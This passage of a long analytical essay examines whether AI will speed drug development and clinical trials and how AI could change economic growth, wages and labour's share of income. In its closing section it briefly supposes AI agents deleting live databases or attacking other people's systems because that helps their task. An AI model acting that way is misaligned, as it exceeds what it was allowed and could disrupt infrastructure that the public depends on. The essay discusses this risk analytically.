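| Choosing a target | Varies, often after decades of biology | Often unknown until phase II | Ideas about what causes the disease | The need for proof in people |
| Designing a molecule | 4.5 years | 49 per cent | Most of the search | Making and testing the compounds |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 1 year | 31 per cent | Predictions of harm | The time animals take to react |
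| Phase I | 1.5 years | 46 per cent | The safety of the drugs that enter | Observation of the volunteers |
| Phase II | 2.5 years | 66 per cent | The choice of target and patients | The time the illness takes to respond |
| Phase III | 2.5 years | 30 per cent | Recruitment and paperwork | Long follow-up |
| Approval | 1.5 years | 9 per cent | Drafting and checking documents | The regulator's judgement |
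| Manufacture and delivery | Starts during the trials and never ends | No standard figure | Production methods and logistics | Factories, clinics and money |

The whole path takes 13.5 years, and about 12 per cent of the drugs that enter trials win approval. Later estimates are similar or slightly worse. OpenAI says clinical trials take nearly 7.5 years on average and notes that the cost of developing a drug doubles roughly every nine years. Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for faster trials, writes in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that about 10 per cent of drugs that enter trials succeed and that the phase III failure rate is about 42 per cent.

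Most drug failures happen in Phase II, because it is usually the first test of whether a drug helps patients. Often the molecule does what its designers wanted, but its target matters less to the disease than they had believed, so a better-designed molecule for the same target would also fail.

Teslo separates two things that AI might improve, the success rate of drugs and the speed of trials. Speeding up only the work before trials would have a limited effect. Suppose a drug takes 12 years to reach patients, 4 of them before trials begin. If AI cuts those 4 years to 6 months, the path still takes 8.5 years. Even instant design would leave 8 years, so the path could become at most 1.5 times as fast.

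Suppose instead that AI raises the success rate to 30 per cent. Of every 100 drugs that enter trials, 30 would reach patients, up from 10, but each would still take 12 years. With both improvements, patients would get three times as many new drugs, and each would take 8.5 years.

This is a serious problem for the November forecast. A drug that takes 8.5 years has to enter design by about May 2028 to reach patients within a decade of Amodei's statement. But in June he did not expect the great acceleration before the middle of 2028. By his own dates, most cures from accelerated biology will miss the deadline unless trials also become much shorter. Drugs already in development could still meet it.

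Hassabis sees clinical trials as less of an obstacle. In an interview with Roberto Nickson, *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything (Google DeepMind CEO Interview)* (2026), he agreed that drugs would still need trials, but said that the search for the right molecule takes "all the time, and a lot of the cost". He is partly right about cost, since companies have to recover what they spend on the many drugs that fail. By Paul and colleagues' figures, he is wrong about time, since only 5.5 of the 13.5 years come before the first trial. Nickson observed that if testing took ten years, cutting the search to weeks would still leave a ten-year wait.

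Even Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's work in the life sciences, told SiliconANGLE (2025) that AI could not speed up clinical trials, though he said Claude could cut the time needed for some regulatory reports from several days to minutes. AI can also partly address the missing information and slow operations that Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis and sits on Anthropic's board, counts among the causes of delay (MedCity News, 2026).

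### Whether AI can find the right targets

Many people in the field doubt that AI addresses the hard part. Mahajan, in *AI After Drug Development*, argues that finding candidate drugs was never the bottleneck, though he works for a company that uses AI to develop cancer treatments. Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, calls the ten-year timelines "complete BS". According to NDTV's *Cancer Will Be History In 10 Years*, Vertex had about 50 AI companies search through 10,000 compounds, and none produced a working drug on its own. The same article cites the cardiologist Eric Topol and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who think current models capture too little about biological causes to produce cures reliably.

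Amodei replies that these critics picture AI as a tool for analysing data, whereas he means a virtual biologist that does nearly everything human biologists do. It would choose experiments, direct people or robots to carry them out, and invent new ways of measuring. Leiden's test is good evidence about the search tools Vertex tried, but weak evidence about such a system, which nobody has yet built.

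The case for the virtual biologist rests on how biology has progressed. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress. He thinks these discoveries depend more on talent than on funding, because the same few researchers make several of them, often with little support. He also thinks many could have come earlier. His main example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists had known of since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see how to use for editing genes. Amodei argues that with far more talent, such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast, and most could be pursued in parallel.

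The history of CRISPR supports Amodei's argument less than he suggests. In the 1980s biologists had noticed only odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA. They did not show by experiment that these protect bacteria from viruses until 2007, and gene editing followed within about five years. A brilliant reader of the early papers might have guessed the function sooner, but someone would still have had to do the experiments. Amodei allows for this when he doubts that anyone could get a century of progress in one year.

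A discovery made with AI's help can be just as hard to interpret. Suppose a laboratory studies an enzyme for years and shares its results with an AI system, which then works out what the enzyme does. The AI has made a real contribution, but the discovery would be poor evidence that AI can do without years of human laboratory work.

### What AI-discovered drugs have done in patients

The best evidence that AI can do more than suggest molecules comes from rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The company went from target to a candidate ready for formal safety tests in about 18 months, compared with Paul and colleagues' estimate of 4.5 years.

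In a phase IIa trial in China, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, doctors randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo, although some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea. The researchers also measured how much air patients could forcibly breathe out, which rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the 17 on placebo.

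This is a promising result for a disease that existing drugs only slow down. But the groups were very small, and their plausible ranges overlap. The range for the highest dose runs from a gain of 11 millilitres to a gain of 186, and the range for placebo runs from a loss of 116 millilitres to a gain of 76. Twelve weeks is also too short to tell whether patients live longer. To show that, Insilico would need a much larger and longer trial, and AI has not made that stage of drug development faster.

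*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, gives the most useful count across many drugs. Of the AI-discovered drugs it covers, 21 of 24 (88 per cent) succeeded in phase I and 4 of 10 (40 per cent) in phase II. The phase I rate is far above Paul and colleagues' 54 per cent, which suggests that AI helps to design molecules that people tolerate. The phase II rate is hardly better than Paul and colleagues' 34 per cent, and with only ten drugs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent.

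If both rates held, and phase III and approval went as usual, about 22 per cent of AI-discovered drugs would get from trial entry to approval, compared with 12 per cent on the older figures. That would nearly double the number of new drugs, which is less than the tripling in the example but still a large benefit. The estimate assumes that these early drugs are typical, but companies may have started with the easier targets. Companies also decide for themselves which drugs to call AI-discovered.

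Results from later trials are scarce and mixed. In 2025, the biotechnology company Recursion dropped REC-994, a drug it had found with AI to treat malformed blood vessels in the brain, after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit. At the end of that year, Takeda announced that its psoriasis pill zasocitinib had outperformed a placebo in phase III. The pill's designers relied heavily on computer simulation, but they chose a target that was already well known, so the trial did little to test whether AI can discover what causes a disease. NDTV reports that no AI-designed drug had achieved full clinical adoption by 2026.

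Isomorphic Labs, despite Hassabis's prestige, has not got this far. He had promised trials by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*. In October, CzechCrunch's *Vede je jeden z otců AI a z Evropy chtějí změnit* reported that the company, founded in 2021, still had no drug in human trials. On 17 November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding and positive laboratory results in cancer and immune diseases, and described its first programmes as heading towards trials. If one of them enters trials at the end of the year and takes the usual eight years, it will be approved at the end of 2034, though it will most likely fail before then, as most drugs do.

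### How short a trial could be

How soon new drugs reach patients therefore depends on whether trials can be smaller and faster. Amodei thinks they can. He blames much of their slowness on drugs that barely work, such as the average cancer drug, which adds a few months of life and has serious side effects. Showing that such a drug does more good than harm takes a very large study. When a drug works very well, the evidence arrives sooner and regulators move faster. He expects drugs like that to take about a year from start to finish.

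The statistics support a good part of this. For a measurement such as blood pressure, the number of patients needed in each group is roughly

n = 16 × (s/d)²

where s is how much patients vary and d is the average difference the drug makes. This gives researchers an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect by the usual standard. If the drug's effect is a fifth of the normal variation, they need about 400 patients in each group. If the effect is as large as the variation, 16 are enough.

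Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines for Covid, which regulators cleared in about nine months. Pfizer and BioNTech's phase III trial produced its main result in under four months. Of the 170 people who caught Covid, 162 had received the placebo, which left little doubt that the vaccine worked. But the trial was fast partly because it had about 43,000 volunteers during a pandemic. With a rarer disease, it would have taken far longer to reach 170 cases, however good the vaccine.

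Osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, lacks that advantage. Teslo explains that researchers have an unusually good animal model for how drugs will act in women after menopause, a rat without ovaries. As a result, 84 per cent of phase III trials of osteoporosis drugs succeed, compared with 58 per cent across all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late development. Companies have to show that a drug prevents fractures, which are rare and unpredictable, so a phase III trial takes 10,000 to 16,000 people, three to five years, and $500 million to $1 billion.

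Her example shows that confidence in a drug doesn't shorten its trial. It doesn't quite refute Amodei, whose 2024 argument was about drugs with much larger effects. A smaller trial could be enough to show that a drug abolished fractures, but the need to test safety would still limit how small or short the trial could be. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, doctors can only be fairly sure that it affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. A treatment meant for hundreds of millions of healthy people needs at least that much assurance, and detecting harm that takes two years to appear requires two years of follow-up.

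Slow trials also affect which drugs companies develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study that compared blood cancers, where American regulators usually accept early signs of success, with solid tumours, where they do so about half the time. Blood cancers attracted 112 per cent more private investment than solid tumours. Each year saved in getting a treatment to market raised investment by an estimated 7 to 23 per cent. So if AI supplies many good drug candidates but trials stay as they are, companies will probably favour diseases whose trials give quick results and neglect slow ones, such as dementia and ageing.

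The usual remedy is a surrogate endpoint, an early sign that reliably predicts the benefit patients care about, as bone density might for fractures. AI could help find such signs by searching data from many past trials. Amodei thinks reliable biological markers of ageing may be the most important requirement for extending lifespan, because researchers could then test a treatment without waiting for people to die. Such markers are also the only way to test his forecast of 150-year lifespans soon, since nobody alive today can reach 150 before the late 2050s.

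A bad surrogate is dangerous, however, and it takes long trials to tell a good one from a bad one. In 2021 American regulators approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain, although two large trials had given conflicting results on whether it slowed mental decline. Its maker, Biogen, discontinued it in 2024. A later drug, lecanemab, also clears amyloid and slowed decline by 27 per cent over 18 months, so the marker has some value, but it can't replace measuring what happens to patients. Proving that a marker of ageing predicts a longer life would be harder still, because researchers would have to follow people for decades.

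Regulation can also add years that science does not require. Researchers and officials took 12 years to get bone density accepted as a trial endpoint, which Teslo blames on scattered data, weak funding and an opaque procedure. She recommends that the United States copy Australia, where most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval and a notification to the regulator. Industry leaders told her that trials there start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast. Good organisation can also speed up trials. Within about 100 days of starting in 2020, Britain's RECOVERY trial found that the cheap steroid dexamethasone cut deaths among Covid patients on ventilators by a third. The doctors did this without AI, but they needed an outcome they could observe within 28 days.

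Amodei's most ambitious reply is that better cell models, animal models or simulations could predict a drug's effects in people, so fewer trials would be needed. Isomorphic is building such simulations. Teslo objects that most AI systems for drug development learn mainly from cells and animals, which resemble people imperfectly. To predict human trials well, these systems need data from human trials, which makes the trials the slowest step in improving the systems. She therefore wants many more small early trials, run mainly to learn how drugs behave in the body. This seems the most practical way to speed up both sides of the problem, and it depends more on governments and hospitals than on AI companies.

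### Tuberculosis and the people a cure does not reach

Even an excellent drug ends a disease only if it reaches nearly everyone who needs it. Amodei has a personal reason to care about faster cures, because his father died of hepatitis C a few years before drugs arrived that cure about 95 per cent of patients, as Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses* reports. Yet by 2022, almost a decade after the first of these drugs went on sale, only about a fifth of people with chronic hepatitis C had received treatment, according to the World Health Organization (WHO).

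Tuberculosis has been curable since the 1950s. A four- to six-month course of cheap antibiotics cures nearly nine in ten people who take it for the ordinary form of the disease. Yet the WHO estimated in its 2025 report that 10.7 million people fell ill with tuberculosis in 2024 and 1.23 million died from it, more than from any other single infectious agent.

Most of the reasons have little to do with discovery. Health services diagnosed and reported only 8.3 million of the 10.7 million new tuberculosis cases. Many patients live far from a clinic or can't afford to miss work, and many stop taking the pills when they feel better, which helps resistant strains spread. Poor food and crowded housing keep producing new cases. Countries and donors spent $5.9 billion on the disease in 2024, well short of the $22 billion a year they had agreed to reach by 2027.

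Doctors never had a cure for smallpox, but vaccination campaigns wiped it out in the 1970s. By OpenAI's figure, it had killed 300 million people in the twentieth century. The campaigns were easier because one dose of vaccine gave long protection, the virus lived only in humans, and anybody could recognise the rash. A campaign against tuberculosis would be far harder, because a quarter of the world's people carry the bacterium, usually without symptoms.

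Amodei accepts that developing a cure is different from eradicating a disease, and he is less confident that AI will reduce poverty than that it will advance science. He hopes AI will plan eradication campaigns better and invent treatments that are easier to deliver, such as a single-dose malaria vaccine or a way to stop mosquitoes from carrying the parasite. He suggests that perhaps half of the health benefits from AI could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years.

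Designing for easy delivery is a good idea, and a highly effective single-dose vaccine against tuberculosis in adults would do more than another course of pills. AI already helps a little with diagnosis. Since 2021 the WHO has recommended software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, though it still needs an X-ray machine, electricity and a health worker who can start treatment. Delivering half the benefits in ten years would be much faster than the spread of hepatitis C drugs or tuberculosis antibiotics, and Amodei himself calls for a huge effort by governments and charities to achieve it.

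## Productivity and economic growth

Economic growth matters for health as well as for comfort, because cures reach poor patients only if someone pays for the clinics. Growth here means the yearly rise, after inflation, in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces. Rich economies now grow by about 2 per cent a year. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei suggests that AI may make 10 to 20 per cent a year possible.

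### From a tenth of a point to 30 per cent a year

Published forecasts differ even more than that. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) converts several of them into annual rates and compares them with the long-run trend in world GDP per person of 2.07 per cent a year.

Such rates are easier to grasp as doubling times. An economy growing at an annual rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is 35 years at 2 per cent and 2.6 years at 30 per cent. The last two columns of the table apply this formula to the rates that O'Neill and colleagues derived.

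| Forecast | Growth a year | Doubling time | Output after ten years at that rate (now = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past trend | 2.07% | 34 years | 1.2 |
| Daron Acemoglu | 2.19% | 32 years | 1.2 |
| Goldman Sachs | 2.74% | 26 years | 1.3 |
| Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh | 18% | 4.2 years | 5.2 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |

Over a working life from age 20 to 65, the economy would double about 17 times at the bottom rate and once at the trend rate.

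The forecasts rest on different assumptions and cover different periods, though. Acemoglu estimated the effect of existing kinds of AI on the American economy over ten years. In Korinek and Suh's scenario, growth reaches 18 per cent only after 20 years in which machines take over all work. Aschenbrenner wrote that growth of 30 per cent or more "could" come by the end of the decade, but gave no probability. O'Neill and colleagues attributed most of the gap to AI researchers' expectation of AGI, which most economists do not share. The low estimates are also based only on the abilities of models such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

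### The low estimate

Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, made the best-known low estimate. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) starts from Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, if a task becomes cheaper, total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) rises by the percentage saving multiplied by the task's share of all spending. For example, if bookkeeping is 1 per cent of the economy and AI halves its cost, productivity rises by 0.5 per cent.

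For AI as a whole, the calculation multiplies four numbers:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

In Acemoglu's calculation, AI could affect 19.9 per cent of tasks, and firms would find it profitable to hand 23 per cent of those tasks to AI within ten years. AI saves 27 per cent of the labour cost of each task handed over, and labour makes up 53.5 per cent of total cost. Multiplying these four figures gives a productivity rise of 0.66 per cent over the decade, or less than 0.07 per cent a year. GDP rises a little more, because better technology attracts investment. Acemoglu puts the GDP rise at between 0.93 and 1.56 per cent over ten years, and O'Neill and colleagues' figure of 0.12 percentage points a year is the middle of that range.

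Every input comes from early evidence. Around the time GPT-4 came out, OpenAI researchers produced the ratings of which tasks AI could affect. The 23 per cent comes from a study of computer vision, not the language models that most people now mean by AI. The 27 per cent is the average of two experiments from 2023. In one, ChatGPT cut the time that several hundred professionals needed for short writing tasks by 40 per cent. In the other, an AI assistant helped more than 5,000 customer-support workers resolve 14 per cent more problems per hour.

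These choices exclude superintelligence. An AI that could do any intellectual task would affect far more than a fifth of the economy and save more than a quarter of the labour. Acemoglu also sets aside the possibility that AI will transform science, because he thinks this is unlikely to happen on a large scale within ten years. He lists four ways in which AI could raise productivity: automating more tasks, helping people with the tasks they keep, improving tasks that machines already do, and creating new tasks. The essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticises his estimate for covering only the first two.

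Acemoglu's own revisions have been small. The first draft, in April 2024, gave 0.71 per cent, or 0.55 per cent after allowing for tasks harder to learn than those in the experiments. The published version lowered these figures to 0.66 and 0.53 per cent. The economist Tyler Cowen remarked in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that he would find an annual rise of 0.71 percentage points plausible, which is about ten times what Acemoglu meant.

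Later economists have used the same formula with different inputs. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, describes three possible paths to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. The same multiplication gives a first approximation of each path.

| Estimate | Tasks AI can affect | Share of these done with AI | Gain on each task | Labour's share | Rise in productivity |
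|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, over ten years | 0.199 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.535 | 0.7% |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest change by 2030 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.7% |
| Substantial change by 2030 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 3.2% |
| Extreme change by 2030 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 14.4% |

Korinek and colleagues measure the gain on each task in logarithms, so a gain of 0.30 cuts the task's cost by about a quarter, and 0.80 cuts it by just over half. In their cautious scenario, the economy gains about as much by 2030 as Acemoglu expected in a full decade. In their extreme scenario, where AI does nearly half of today's intellectual work, productivity rises about 20 times as much as in Acemoglu's estimate. Firms also buy far more equipment, so GDP ends up 32 per cent higher than it would have been without AI and grows by 15 per cent in the scenario's final year.

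The formula therefore allows fast growth if the inputs are large enough. The disagreement is about how much AI will be able to do and how quickly firms will use it. The second column shows slow adoption, the theme of *AI as Normal Technology*. The American public leans towards the middle scenario. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 adults in August 2026 and ran the answers through their model, and the median result was GDP 8.6 per cent higher by 2030. Opinions varied widely, and about 30 per cent of respondents thought AI would save no time at all, even on tasks that suit it.

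### The high estimate

The highest growth forecasts assume that a shortage of workers would no longer limit production. At present, an economy can build more machines but not more workers, so each extra machine has fewer people to operate it and adds less output than the last. Investment alone therefore cannot keep growth going. If AI and robots could do all the work, the economy could build its workers too. Some of the output would pay for more machine workers, which would increase output and pay for still more of them.

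In such an economy a simple equation gives the growth rate:

growth = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Korinek and colleagues assume that American capital is worth 3.5 years of output and that 5 per cent of it wears out each year. If people invest a quarter of output, growth is 0.25/3.5 − 0.05, or about 2 per cent a year. One way to reach 30 per cent growth would be to invest 35 per cent of output in machines that each year produce as much as they cost to buy, which gives 0.35 × 1 − 0.05 = 0.30. Some equipment already pays for itself that quickly, but no whole economy has, with its power stations and buildings included.

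Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get a similar rate from the growth of computing power. They argue that once production no longer needs people, output can grow about as fast as the stock of computers and robots. They put that growth at 20 to 30 per cent a year, the historical pace of Moore's law (the long trend towards cheaper and more powerful chips). They assume that energy and other hardware will not run short, and they leave out any breakthrough that would speed up the trend. The assumption about energy is generous, given the opposition data centres already meet.

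Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at the research group Epoch AI, argued in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) that growth could also speed up from year to year. If technology stays the same, doubling all the workers and machines doubles output. But some of the new workers do research, so technology improves and output more than doubles. Korinek and colleagues use an estimate that doubling research effort eventually raises the stock of useful ideas by about 27 per cent. With twice the workers and 27 per cent better technology, the economy would produce about 2.5 times as much and could double its workers and machines again sooner.

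A similar feedback loop may have existed for most of history. More food allowed more people to live, and more people had more ideas about how to grow food. The loop ended when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI workers would restore it, since a richer economy would build more of them.

Epoch's GATE model (2025) turns the argument into a simulation. Investors buy computing power, which allows AI to take over more tasks. This raises output and the return on further investment. The model includes costs of expanding quickly, so investors can't build everything at once. It helps identify which assumptions matter, but it cannot show that AI will learn the remaining tasks once it has enough computing power, because that is one of its assumptions.

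Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and physical shortages, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They still concluded only that such growth is plausible and that high confidence in it is unwarranted. Both later founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they now have a stake in the answer.

The research part of the loop may also be slow. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the extra research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 per cent by 2030, because ideas accumulate over decades and research still needs physical work. They call this a probable lower bound, since their model leaves out the possibility that AI research makes AI better at automating tasks. Such feedback is most of what people mean by an intelligence explosion, so the result is little evidence about whether one will happen.

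### Tasks that stay slow

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones raised the main theoretical objection to explosive growth in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). An economy needs many kinds of work, and plenty of one kind does not make up for too little of another. If AI makes some tasks almost free, people spend most of their money on the rest, and the tasks that improve slowly, which economists call weak links, limit how fast the economy grows.

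A simple version of their production function has two kinds of task. Machines do a share β of the tasks and people do the remainder:

Y = [β^(1/σ) × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−β)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is output, K the amount of machine work and L the amount of human work. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can replace another. If σ is above 1, a plentiful task can largely make up for a scarce one. If it is below 1, it cannot. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which simplifies the formula to

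Y = 1 / (β²/K + (1−β)²/L)

If machines do half of the tasks, and there is one worker and one machine of equal ability, output is 1/(0.25 + 0.25) = 2, and half of all spending goes to the human tasks. With 100 machines, output not quite doubles, to 1/(0.0025 + 0.25) = 3.96, and 99 per cent of spending goes to the human tasks. Even with infinitely many machines, output could not exceed 4. This applies the bottleneck formula for research to a whole economy, where workers can move to the slow tasks.

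Farming followed this pattern. It employed about two-fifths of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent today, although farmers produce far more food. As food became cheaper, people did not buy proportionally more of it but spent the savings on housing, schools and medicine, where productivity has risen much more slowly.

The objection is strong while important tasks remain for people, but it weakens quickly as the number of those tasks falls. If the 100 machines could do 90 per cent of the tasks instead of half, output would be 55. If they could do all of them, the worker could work alongside them and output would be 101. In this example, teaching machines more kinds of work raises output far more than building more machines.

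The Yale economist Restrepo (2025) separates bottleneck work, which growth cannot do without, from accessory work, which it can. He defines AGI as able to do all economically valuable work given enough computing power. In his model, the economy automates every bottleneck as computing power grows, and output then rises in proportion to computing power. People may keep some accessory work, but this does not limit growth. The conclusion follows from his definition of AGI, so it is not evidence about whether AI will ever do all bottleneck work.

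Checking AI output could remain a weak link even in the long run. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that people's capacity to verify and audit this output will be the scarce resource. This fits much present experience, since a firm that receives a thousand AI-written contracts still wants someone to be accountable for them. But machines can do some of the checking, as proof-checking software already does in mathematics. Human checking would therefore limit growth only where no reliable automatic test exists or where people insist on a human signature.

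The value of σ is also uncertain. Korinek and colleagues report estimates both below and above 1. These come from economies in which people did most tasks, so they may be a poor guide to one in which machines do nearly all of them.

### What firms have gained so far

Experiments on single tasks usually find larger gains than studies of firms' final output. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a software study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match.

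The weak-link argument predicts this gap between the increase in code written and the increase in software released. If people wrote code 2.8 times as fast and did everything else at the old speed, a 30 per cent rise in releases would mean that coding had been only about 36 per cent of the work. The rest would be deciding what to build, testing it, fixing it and getting approval. This estimate is rough, because 180 per cent is the largest effect the study found and some of the extra code may have been worthless. The missing downloads could also mean that developers are releasing more software than people want.

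Profits show a similar gap. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion said they were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37 per cent. Such surveys record what managers believe, and they can miss gains that competition passes on to customers as lower prices.

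Workers can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 experiment, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but many programmers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. The remaining tasks were probably the ones where AI helped least, so METR no longer considered the results reliable. The refusals suggest that programmers had come to value the tools, but they do not show how much time the tools save.

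Anthropic used people's conversations with Claude to estimate AI's effect on the whole economy. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says AI Could Nearly Double US Productivity Growth* explains that Anthropic had Claude estimate how long tasks take with and without AI, then weighted the savings by the share of each occupation's time they affect and by the occupation's earnings. This gave an extra 1.8 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year for a decade. Anthropic later measured how often Claude completes tasks successfully and, after allowing for failures, cut the estimate to little more than 1 point.

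Both figures are far above Acemoglu's, but they rely on time estimates made by Claude and on conversations in which people had already chosen to use it. Korinek and colleagues, writing for the same company, start from gains about a quarter as large because evidence from field trials and leading firms doesn't support larger ones.

The effect is still too small to see in national statistics. In late 2025, 18 per cent of American firms used AI, according to census figures that Korinek and colleagues cite. The scenarios assume that by mid-2026 AI could affect 14 per cent of the economy's tasks and that people used it for a tenth of those. Multiplying as before, with a gain of 0.35 on each task, gives a total productivity rise of about 0.3 per cent since 2024. Productivity statistics vary by more than that from year to year for other reasons.

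All of this evidence is about systems that help people or do part of a job. It can show that present AI has not transformed the economy and which tasks hold firms back, but not whether a system able to do every task would meet the same obstacles, since such a system would also do the testing and planning. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios start from the same 2026 figures and barely differ before 2028, so current data fit all of them. The most useful sign in the next few years would be a narrower gap between activity and finished products, because that would mean AI had begun to take over the slow tasks too.

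### How output can rise while wages fall

The distribution of income can't be predicted from a growth forecast alone. Total wages equal output multiplied by labour's share of it, so they fall if that share falls faster than output rises.

The weak-link example shows how this could happen. Suppose there are 100 machines for every worker, each machine is as productive as a worker at any task it can do, and AI gradually learns more of the tasks.

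| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Labour's share of income | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 | 99% | 3.9 |
| 90% | 55 | 55% | 31 |
| 95% | 87 | 22% | 19 |
| 99% | 101 | 1% | 1 |

Wages rise at first, because people do the scarce work that everyone needs. Then so little of that work remains that workers compete for it, and the wage falls back to its starting level of 1, which is what a machine earns for the same work, while output is 101 times as high. Restrepo reaches the same result in general form, with wages moving towards the cost of the computing power that could do a person's work and labour's share of income tending to zero. In Korinek and Suh's scenario, wages also rise and then collapse before machines can do everything. A period of rising wages would therefore be weak evidence that workers were safe.

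Korinek and colleagues model what could happen by 2030 in more realistic detail. They separate workers in cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office jobs, from all other workers. Cognitive occupations employ 62 per cent of American workers, and in their model AI directly affects only this group. The table compares each scenario with an economy without AI, except that the rows on unemployment and labour's share give 2030 levels.

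| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total labour income | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

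In the extreme scenario, the economy is a third larger, but workers as a whole earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI. Owners of capital receive almost all of the gain. Electricians and nursing assistants do very well, while office workers lose because their pay falls and many have no job. The electricians' gains may not last, since the model leaves out advances in robotics.

Workers' share of the gain depends heavily on how easily the economy can add capital. When AI takes over a task, the money that paid a worker now pays for chips, power and buildings. If suppliers can add these quickly, competition keeps their price down, goods become cheaper and wages buy more. If they are scarce, their owners can charge more, which leaves less for wages. In the extreme scenario, average wages end up 30 per cent higher than without AI if unlimited capital is available at the usual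 return, but 9 per cent lower if the supply of capital responds only a third as strongly as Korinek and colleagues assume. A shortage of data centres would therefore slow growth and reduce workers' share of it.

The gains could in principle compensate the losers. In the extreme scenario, a yearly transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together, would restore the income of cognitive workers and leave everyone else more than 20 per cent better off. Korinek and colleagues note that no government has made transfers that large in response to new technology. They describe a worse case, in which AI replaces many workers but makes their tasks only moderately cheaper, and capital is scarce. GDP then rises by 7 per cent, and compensation would take 84 per cent of the increase.

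Even these results may make the transition look easier than it would be. In the model, an accountant who finds work as an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, and unemployed people's lower spending doesn't put others out of work.

In its June economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) calls sharing the gains from AI the central challenge, ahead of producing them. Basu (2026), a former chief economist of the World Bank, argues that AGI could raise living standards everywhere but also cut demand for labour so far that it causes unrest and conflict. He adds that if a few thousand people controlled AGI, even today's millionaires could end up in the underclass. He proposes a "universal basic share", a limit on how much of the world's wealth any person or small group may hold.

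People who live on income support depend on whoever pays it, and once owners no longer need workers, a strike achieves nothing. Basu's proposed limit on wealth would leave the public with more power to insist on its share. But some authority would have to impose the limit on the richest people in the world, across borders, and this would be much easier before they became that rich. O'Neill and colleagues prefer to use part of the gains to guarantee everyone a job in fields that markets undervalue, such as care or environmental repair, because they fear that income alone would leave people without a purpose.

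National policies of either kind would reach only a country's own residents. The United States could tax its AI companies to support office workers who lost their jobs to AI, but a country with few chips and no AI companies would have little of the new income to tax, even if its people had lost their jobs to AI too.

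## How AI agents could disrupt digital infrastructure by accident

Firms get large productivity gains from AI agents only if they let the agents work on live systems, and an agent that can repair a database can also delete it. The risk becomes a public concern when the system is part of critical digital infrastructure, meaning the networks, cloud services and software that power, water, payments, transport, health care and communication depend on. Agents could disrupt this infrastructure without anyone intending it, either by making a mistake in a system they have permission to change or by attacking other people's systems because doing so helps with their task.

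### Mistakes with legitimate access

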